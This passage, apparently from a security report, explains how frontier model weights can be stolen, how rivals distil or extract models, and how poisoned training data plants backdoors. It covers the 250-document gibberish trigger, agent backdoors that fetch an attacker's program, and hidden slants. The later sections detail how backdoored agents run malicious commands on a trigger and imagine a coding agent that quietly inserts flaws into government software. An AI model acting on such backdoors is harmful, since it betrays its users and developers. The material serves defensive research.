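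Brown and colleagues also calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p) to the power T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day. If p is 0.1%, as they assume, a text-only theft of the full-size weights would succeed about 0.2% of the time, and one of the compressed weights about 83% of the time. The second figure depends heavily on p, and would fall to about 15% if p were 1%.

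Nobody knows the value of p. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula keeps p fixed however much the thief sends, though a thief who sends more would presumably be easier to notice. Running 200,000 accounts without attracting attention would also be a large operation. The table is useful for comparing products and defences, but not for predicting how long a company has before its weights are stolen.

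### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can compress a model much more than a company can, because the thief can accept a version that is slow to unpack and needs repair before it works properly. A company's compressed model still has to answer quickly.

Brown and colleagues tested a method that splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of standard patterns. The compressed file needs to hold only the list and a record of which pattern each group uses. The method then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After stealing the file, the thief unpacks the approximate weights and trains the model a little more to restore its abilities.

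They first tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing scores about 25%. They compressed the model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. The repaired model scored 54.9%. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the compressed file must have kept most of the original model's knowledge.

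At 0.58 bits per parameter, the score dropped to 48.4%. The times in the right-hand column of the table are based on similar compression, so they may be for a noticeably worse model.

The results were weaker for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. The researchers used only 50 million tokens for the repair, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, and more training might have recovered some of the loss. At about 3 bits per parameter, a standard compression method did as well as theirs.

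Brown and colleagues say that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. They base the upper figure on their finding that larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per parameter, the weights stayed very close to the originals. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would fit into 12.5 gigabytes, and a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second could transfer it in about three and a half hours. But they did not test whether the compressed Llama model could still answer questions. Fourfold compression is common and roughly fourteenfold has worked on one small model, but hundredfold compression of a useful model is still conjecture.

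They also tried to make weights harder to compress by training a small model so that its weights had fewer regular patterns. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder, which would hardly slow a thief down.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

Simple filters can catch a thief who sends the weights as long strings of numbers, or as text that a language model would be unlikely to write. They are much less useful against data hidden in fluent sentences. Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter check based on how language models choose their words.

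At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random. The randomness comes from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, so rerunning the same model with the same prompt and seed should give almost exactly the same answer. An intruder who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens, and those tokens will no longer match the rerun.

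In the proposed system, the company logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server picks some answers at random and recalculates what the model should have written. Checking an answer takes less time than writing it did, because the server can check all the positions at once.

A few tokens differ even when nobody has tampered with the output. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and the order depends on how busy the server is. Occasionally the difference changes which token is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each mismatch is to occur without tampering, and flag those that are too unlikely. A careful thief can still hide a small amount of data among the plausible mismatches.

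The method was tested on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the amount of data that a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That slows the theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

That calculation does not account for compression. If the terabyte consisted of weights at two bytes each, and a thief could compress them as much as Brown and colleagues compressed their smallest model, the transfer would take about two weeks instead of 200 days. The check would still be worth having, because without it the compressed file could be transferred in a couple of hours.

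The check also assumes that the intruder has not broken into the checking server, cannot alter the logs or predict which answers the server will pick, and has no other way to get data out. That last assumption will often be false, since an insider could copy the weights to a storage drive instead of hiding them in a chatbot's answers. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, but the published tests don't show how the method would perform on a frontier company's full traffic.

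### Restricting access to the weights

Limits and checks on traffic matter only once an intruder has reached the weights. Several other defences make the weights harder to reach, and the first is to keep fewer copies. RAND's second security level bans weights from staff laptops and requires companies to keep all copies on a limited number of systems that they control and monitor. Most of the other protections depend on this, because a company can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about.

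The next step is to limit how staff can use the weights. Few people need to open the file itself. A researcher fine-tuning a model needs to start a training run and see the results, and software can allow that without letting her copy the weights. RAND recommends keeping this software simple, with as little outside code as possible, so that it has fewer flaws for an intruder to find. At the fourth level, all external connections to the weights go through specialised hardware.

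RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The dispute matters less if people can use the model only through restrictive software, since they then pose a smaller risk than people who can read the weight file.

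A company can require two people to approve the most sensitive actions, such as changing who can access the weights. In the invented case, anyone using the coerced engineer's login to copy the model would then have needed a colleague's approval too. So would a hacker with one stolen password. The rule does not help if both people are working for the thief, or if an intruder can break into the system that enforces it.

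Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but not while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that time too. The processor keeps the weights in an area of memory that other programs cannot read and that even the machine's administrator should be unable to open. This would be especially useful in a partner's data centre, where the administrator does not work for the developer. It would also block the thefts that Brown, Rinberg and their colleagues studied, which start with an intruder who can already read the unencrypted weights.

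RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for regular use in mid-2024. Confidential computing works only if the hardware has no exploitable flaws. RAND's fifth security level adds protection against attackers who learn secrets from a chip's timing or emissions.

RAND doesn't rely on any one of these measures. Its third level requires two independent layers of security, the fourth requires four and the fifth requires eight, because a state may know of several software flaws that nobody has reported. From the fourth level up, the company also has to keep trying to steal its own weights, using both automated tools and human testers.

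Companies can also alter the weights to make a stolen copy harder to assemble. Some pairs of weight tables in a language model affect its answers only through their product. The company can multiply one table by a scrambling matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse, which changes both tables but not their product. If it does this regularly, pieces of the model stolen on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found a partial way around this. A standard calculation on the product gives the same result after every scrambling, and they used it to recover a working layer of a small model with little compute. Recovering the whole model was much harder.

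They had more success with watermarks, which help trace a theft but don't prevent it. They hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, long enough to record when and where the company had made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read it without error after further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A company also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the label, so it couldn't do so if a foreign government kept its copy secret.

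### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had been given access. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers who applied for it, and a model that the French company Mistral had shared with early customers. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024. The two cases show how little control a company keeps once it hands out copies, but not how well a frontier developer's own servers would resist a break-in.

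Little is known about thefts by outsiders. Alper reports for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of weight theft are known. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on the outputs of their models. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences.

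US senators had asked similar questions in the spring, in identical letters to nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up Safe Superintelligence. They requested answers by 20 May. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), the senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them had privileged access to weights. They also asked about vetting and monitoring for everyone in such roles. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) says the senators asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats.

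The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that few have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The theft of weights is also easy to miss, since the original keeps working and the thief can run the copy in private. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the weights online, which a spy would have no reason to do.

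## Copying a model through its public interface

Through distillation, or training on another model's answers, a rival company can acquire many of that model's abilities without ever obtaining its weights.

### How distillation works

The rival starts with a model, known as the student, that already handles language. It writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. Then it throws out the bad ones. For example, it can run code the teacher wrote and keep only the programs that pass their tests, or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. It then fine-tunes the student on the answers that remain.

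NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

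Training adjusts the student's weights to make the following number as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

θ is the student's weights, x is a prompt, and yₜ is the token in position t of the teacher's answer. p_θ(…) is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Σ adds up the logarithms for every token in every saved answer, and N is the number of those tokens. If the student assigns the teacher's token a probability of 50%, that token adds about 0.69 to the total before the division by N. At 99%, it adds about 0.01. L(θ) therefore falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's answers.

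A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. Public interfaces mostly hide these probabilities, so a rival gets less information from each answer. The rival can partly make up for this by prompting the teacher to write out its reasoning, so that the student can be trained on the steps as well as the answer. It can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts, then apply reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

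### Recovering the actual parameters

Distillation produces a new model with different weights, whereas parameter extraction recovers some of the original model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrated parameter extraction on commercial models.

The researchers exploited the last step of a language model's calculation, which multiplies an internal list of numbers by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. For OpenAI's small Ada model, the list had 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens. The 50,000 scores could therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many prompts a customer sent. With the scores from enough prompts, they could count those ways and then calculate the table, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

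OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. But it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose, so the researchers could raise each token until its probability was shown, then work out its original score. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of two old models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that recovering the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000.

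OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The researchers' proposed defences included stopping customers from adjusting scores and reading probabilities in the same request. Even before the changes, the attack recovered only one of the model's many layers, which is not enough to run it. The copying that companies now complain about is distillation.

### The accusations of 2026

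In a letter to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work (Taipei Times, 2026). DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model had alarmed American investors a year earlier. According to passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been developing ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically.

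Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese companies. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
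| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use of several tools together |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for almost four fifths.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models, so this is weaker evidence than the links to named staff would be. But Anthropic's post contains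 no logs, and outsiders can't check those links.

The total of 24,000 accounts is also hard to interpret, because many of them may have served people who only wanted help with their code. ChinaTalk describes a much larger market beyond the handful of labs, in which Chinese developers buy access to Claude through the same kind of proxy for as little as 10% of the official price. Anthropic says that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

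In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fake accounts, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language report *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей*. On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

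The agencies list the models they say each company used, but part of the list can't be right as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on DeepSeek's list. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both its models, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. These problems don't show that the accusations are false, but readers can't treat the lists as carefully checked evidence.

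The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and TechInformed found no public response from any of the three companies Anthropic named. After the advisory, Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment. On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

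China's Ministry of Commerce replied at more length, calling the September accusations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

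The dispute is more about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress than about whether any happened. The agencies call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, when American claims focused on Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claims lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

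The agencies base their conclusion on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but these can't settle the question. A few billion tokens is very little compared with the trillions used to pretrain a large model. However, fine-tuning datasets are small, and good examples can change a model a lot.

### What the answers cost

The price of the answers is easier to estimate. Suppose that each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, and that the companies paid $10 per million tokens:

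16,000,000 × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

16,000 million tokens × $10 per million = $160,000

The real cost could be well above or below this estimate. Coding agents often produce much longer exchanges, and at 10,000 tokens each the cost would rise to $1.6 million. At ChinaTalk's lowest proxy price, the original estimate would fall to $16,000. The estimate also excludes the cost of prompt tokens, staff to write prompts and filter answers, and computing power to train the student model.

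Even $1.6 million is small beside the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost $1,500, and ten billion tokens from all the models it learned from would have cost $100,000, or about 2% of $5.6 million. The omission hardly matters if the agencies mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, but they have a better argument if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop equally good data on its own.

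### What the copy lacks

A thief with stolen weights has the whole model, including abilities that nobody has tested yet. A student model learns only from the teacher's answers it is trained on, so it may do well at coding and still lack the teacher's knowledge of medicine. The rival also needs a capable model to start from, chips and engineers. Even the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who has complained about distillation, wrote in April that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

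DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, quoted by Lawfare, puts V4 about three to six months behind the best models. That is a small gap for anyone hoping to keep a lasting lead, but it doesn't show how much of V4's ability came from distillation.

Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. This is plausible, because a rival collecting answers about coding has little reason to collect refusals. But distillation is no worse than weight theft in this respect, since someone with the weights can train the refusals away.

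Distillation has an advantage over weight theft for a rival that wants to keep up, because stolen weights are a copy of one model at one point in time. A company with working accounts can query each new model when it comes out, combine answers from several developers' models, and reuse the saved answers to train its next student model.

### Is it theft?

Weight theft means taking a file that the owner never offered to anyone, whereas distillation means training a model on answers that the provider supplies, usually for a fee. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission, so a customer who does it outside those limits breaks a contract. American copyright law gives the companies little help because it protects only works with a human author.

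Trade-secret law offers more protection. In the United States, it allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, but not to obtain one by misrepresentation. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the fake accounts and disguised locations look like misrepresentation. The companies would still have to show that what the rivals took was secret, which is hard for an ordinary answer that any subscriber could request and easier for reasoning that the provider hides. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

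"Theft" is therefore too strong a word for distillation in general, though it fits the extraction of hidden reasoning through fake accounts much better. The rest is more accurately described as breach of contract, often with fraud.

Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work without asking. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions pirated books and scraped web articles. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports a similar complaint that Beijing made about American companies in July.

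Tom's Hardware also cites a claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. This is a weak parallel, because Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use. The books are a much better one, because a company that thinks it's allowed to train on a novel without the novelist's permission can't easily argue that training on its chatbot's answers is theft. It can still object to the fake accounts, which its own conduct towards authors doesn't excuse.

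### Telling a distiller from a customer

A single request rarely reveals that the sender is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

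Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Legitimate companies can show some of these signs too, because their software agents also run overnight and their staff may all start using a new tool at once. Some distillers avoid the provider altogether by buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware.

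Even a good detector would flag many innocent customers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever distillers are rare.

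The mildest response is to check who customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also shares technical warning signs with other labs and cloud providers, since a distiller who loses one route can switch to another. Stricter checks also put off some honest customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

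The agencies also suggest that providers change their answers to suspected distillers by limiting the depth of the reasoning, varying the style, or quietly switching the account to a weaker model. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the advice to secretly alter responses covers requests that are malicious with "high confidence", but the advisory's own summary applies it to "suspected" attempts. The difference matters because the 999 honest customers in the example could get worse answers without knowing why, an objection The Next Web also made.

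A provider could give altered answers only to accounts that other evidence links to a distiller, and ask the rest to prove who they are. Even then, the method might not work for long, because the agencies say Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. If an altered answer passes those tests, it enters the rival's training data, and the provider has in effect poisoned the rival's model.

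## How poisoned training data change a model

Outsiders can also poison AI developers' models, and may need very little text to do it. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in models of several sizes with only 250 documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). In a real attack, those documents would also have to get past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the rest of training.

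### Where outsiders can add data

Many training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and anyone can put up a website and wait for Common Crawl to copy it. Attackers can also take over pages that a dataset already includes. Some image datasets are only lists of links, so whoever buys an expired web address on the list decides what later users download from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about $60. That is about 40,000 of the dataset's 400 million captioned images.

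An attacker without a website can post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took archived pages, replaced the existing comments with poisoned text, and ran the pages through the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. Their estimate multiplies three shares:

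3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which a little over 6,000 would have comments. Software can post comments on that many pages. The estimate assumes that the sites accept the comments, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that defences against bots would stop some of them.

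Developers also collect code from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. According to Zhang and colleagues, a tool called Slopinator already packages deliberately faulty code into repositories and uploads them there.

Outsiders can influence fine-tuning by giving bad answers a thumbs-up. Developers often pay contractors to write examples, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could also infiltrate the contractors. Researchers have hardly studied how practical this is. A developer that buys a finished dataset depends on whatever checks the seller made. An employee who can edit the private datasets can poison them directly.

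### How repeated examples become a backdoor

Pretraining, like distillation, minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token in the training text. Suppose a poisoned document has a certain command following a certain rare string. If the model initially gives the command's first token a probability of one in a million, that token adds about 13.8 to the total being averaged. Training adjusts the weights to make the token more likely in that position. After many documents with the same pairing, the probability might reach 90%, and the token would add only about 0.1.

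The clean documents hardly ever contain the rare string, so training on them does little to weaken the pairing. It also teaches the model how to respond to prompts without the string. The model therefore behaves normally until the string appears in a prompt, which makes the backdoor hard to notice.

This probably explains why a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough. If clean text rarely mentions the trigger, another hundred billion tokens of it won't do much to weaken the link. A false claim about a famous company competes with many more claims, because the web is full of text about it.

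### The 250-document experiment

Souly and her colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. That made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times over with different random starting points:

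8 × 3 × 3 = 72

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were intended to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers gave the models 300 new prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably garbled. The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

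The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. In 2024, a team led by Yiming Zhang planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they could not separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. The table compares the assumption that the percentage matters with the assumption that the number matters, for documents of 1,680 tokens.

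| Model size | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Larger training datasets are harder to poison if an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, but easier if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, because they draw on more sources where someone could plant those examples.

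The researchers tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers published saved copies from throughout its training. They resumed training from these copies and added texts that switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Again, the number of poisoned texts mattered much more than their share of the training data. This test doesn't show that 250 would have been enough. In one version, the model learned to switch after four batches of 1,024 poisoned texts, or about 4,100. The minimum may be lower, because models seem to need a certain number of separate weight updates, and packing many poisoned texts into each update wastes some of them.

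Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack required. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest.

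The conditions in these experiments were very different from those at a frontier company. The researchers put the poison straight into the training data, so it never had to pass a filter. Their largest model was small by present standards, and the behaviours they planted in pretraining were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a small model write gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

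### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers continue to train a model on clean data after it has seen the poisoned documents, and this can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success rate. Souly and colleagues then imitated a company's safety training by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English, which almost eliminated the backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew that the attacker wanted German output and chose their examples to match. A company that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't do this, and its ordinary safety training may not cover the backdoor.

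Earlier results on whether backdoors survive further training were mixed. Yiming Zhang's team found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they had planted theirs during fine-tuning.

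In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that a pretraining backdoor can last. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. This training included worked examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning on real tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

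The two triggers produced very different results. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on some machines without the attacker putting it there.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
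| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the share of prompts for which the agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure is appropriate when an attacker can try many times, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability on a single attempt. A success rate of only about 8% per attempt could still produce the highest figure, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93.

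The wording of the poison also mattered. Sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command had almost no effect, reaching 3.2% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. The figures in the table come from documents that mention the pairing in passing, such as a note describing a routine software fix. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the statement as a fact about the world, and that clean examples of good behaviour do not correct it. Such statements are also harder to filter because they look like ordinary technical writing.

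A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. In a single training run with only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A similar amount of poison therefore produced only a weak version of an attack that would be more useful to an attacker. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at these low levels, where it might have done better. They also cite the 250-document study as evidence that such backdoors survive later training, although Souly and colleagues reported that theirs did not.

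Slanted opinions faded more than the file-path backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank the gap from 19 points to less than 3. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 7 of 19 points remained. Larger models therefore lost more of the slant, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment they kept more of the backdoor. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why yet.

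The share of training data that is poisoned can matter, not only the number of poisoned documents. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a certain subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still tended to name the subject as their favourite. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. When an attack has no rare trigger, the clean examples probably pull the model in other directions, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples to outweigh them.

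### What an attacker could make a model do

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The gibberish experiments demonstrate a narrow kind of sabotage that depends on a trigger. Making a frontier model worse at everything would probably take far more poison, and the developer would see the damage in routine tests, since it saves copies of the model throughout training and compares their scores. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are unlikely until AI becomes central to weapons or infrastructure.

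Slanted answers are easier to produce. Draganov and colleagues made GPT-4.1, a commercial model, favour subjects including Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and an outsider would probably control much less of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political slant the least worrying kind of subversion, because testers can find it by asking enough political questions. It is harder to find if the attacker makes it appear only when a prompt contains a password, as Draganov and colleagues also managed to do.

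Hu and colleagues have shown that a trigger can make a small agent run a fixed command. The attacker can replace the program that the command downloads at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes. Intelligence agencies might find a model that adapts its behaviour to the situation more useful. For example, a coding agent might detect that it is working on government software and add a different subtle flaw to each program. Hu and colleagues have not shown that poisoned web pages in pretraining data can teach a model to do this, and it remains conjecture.

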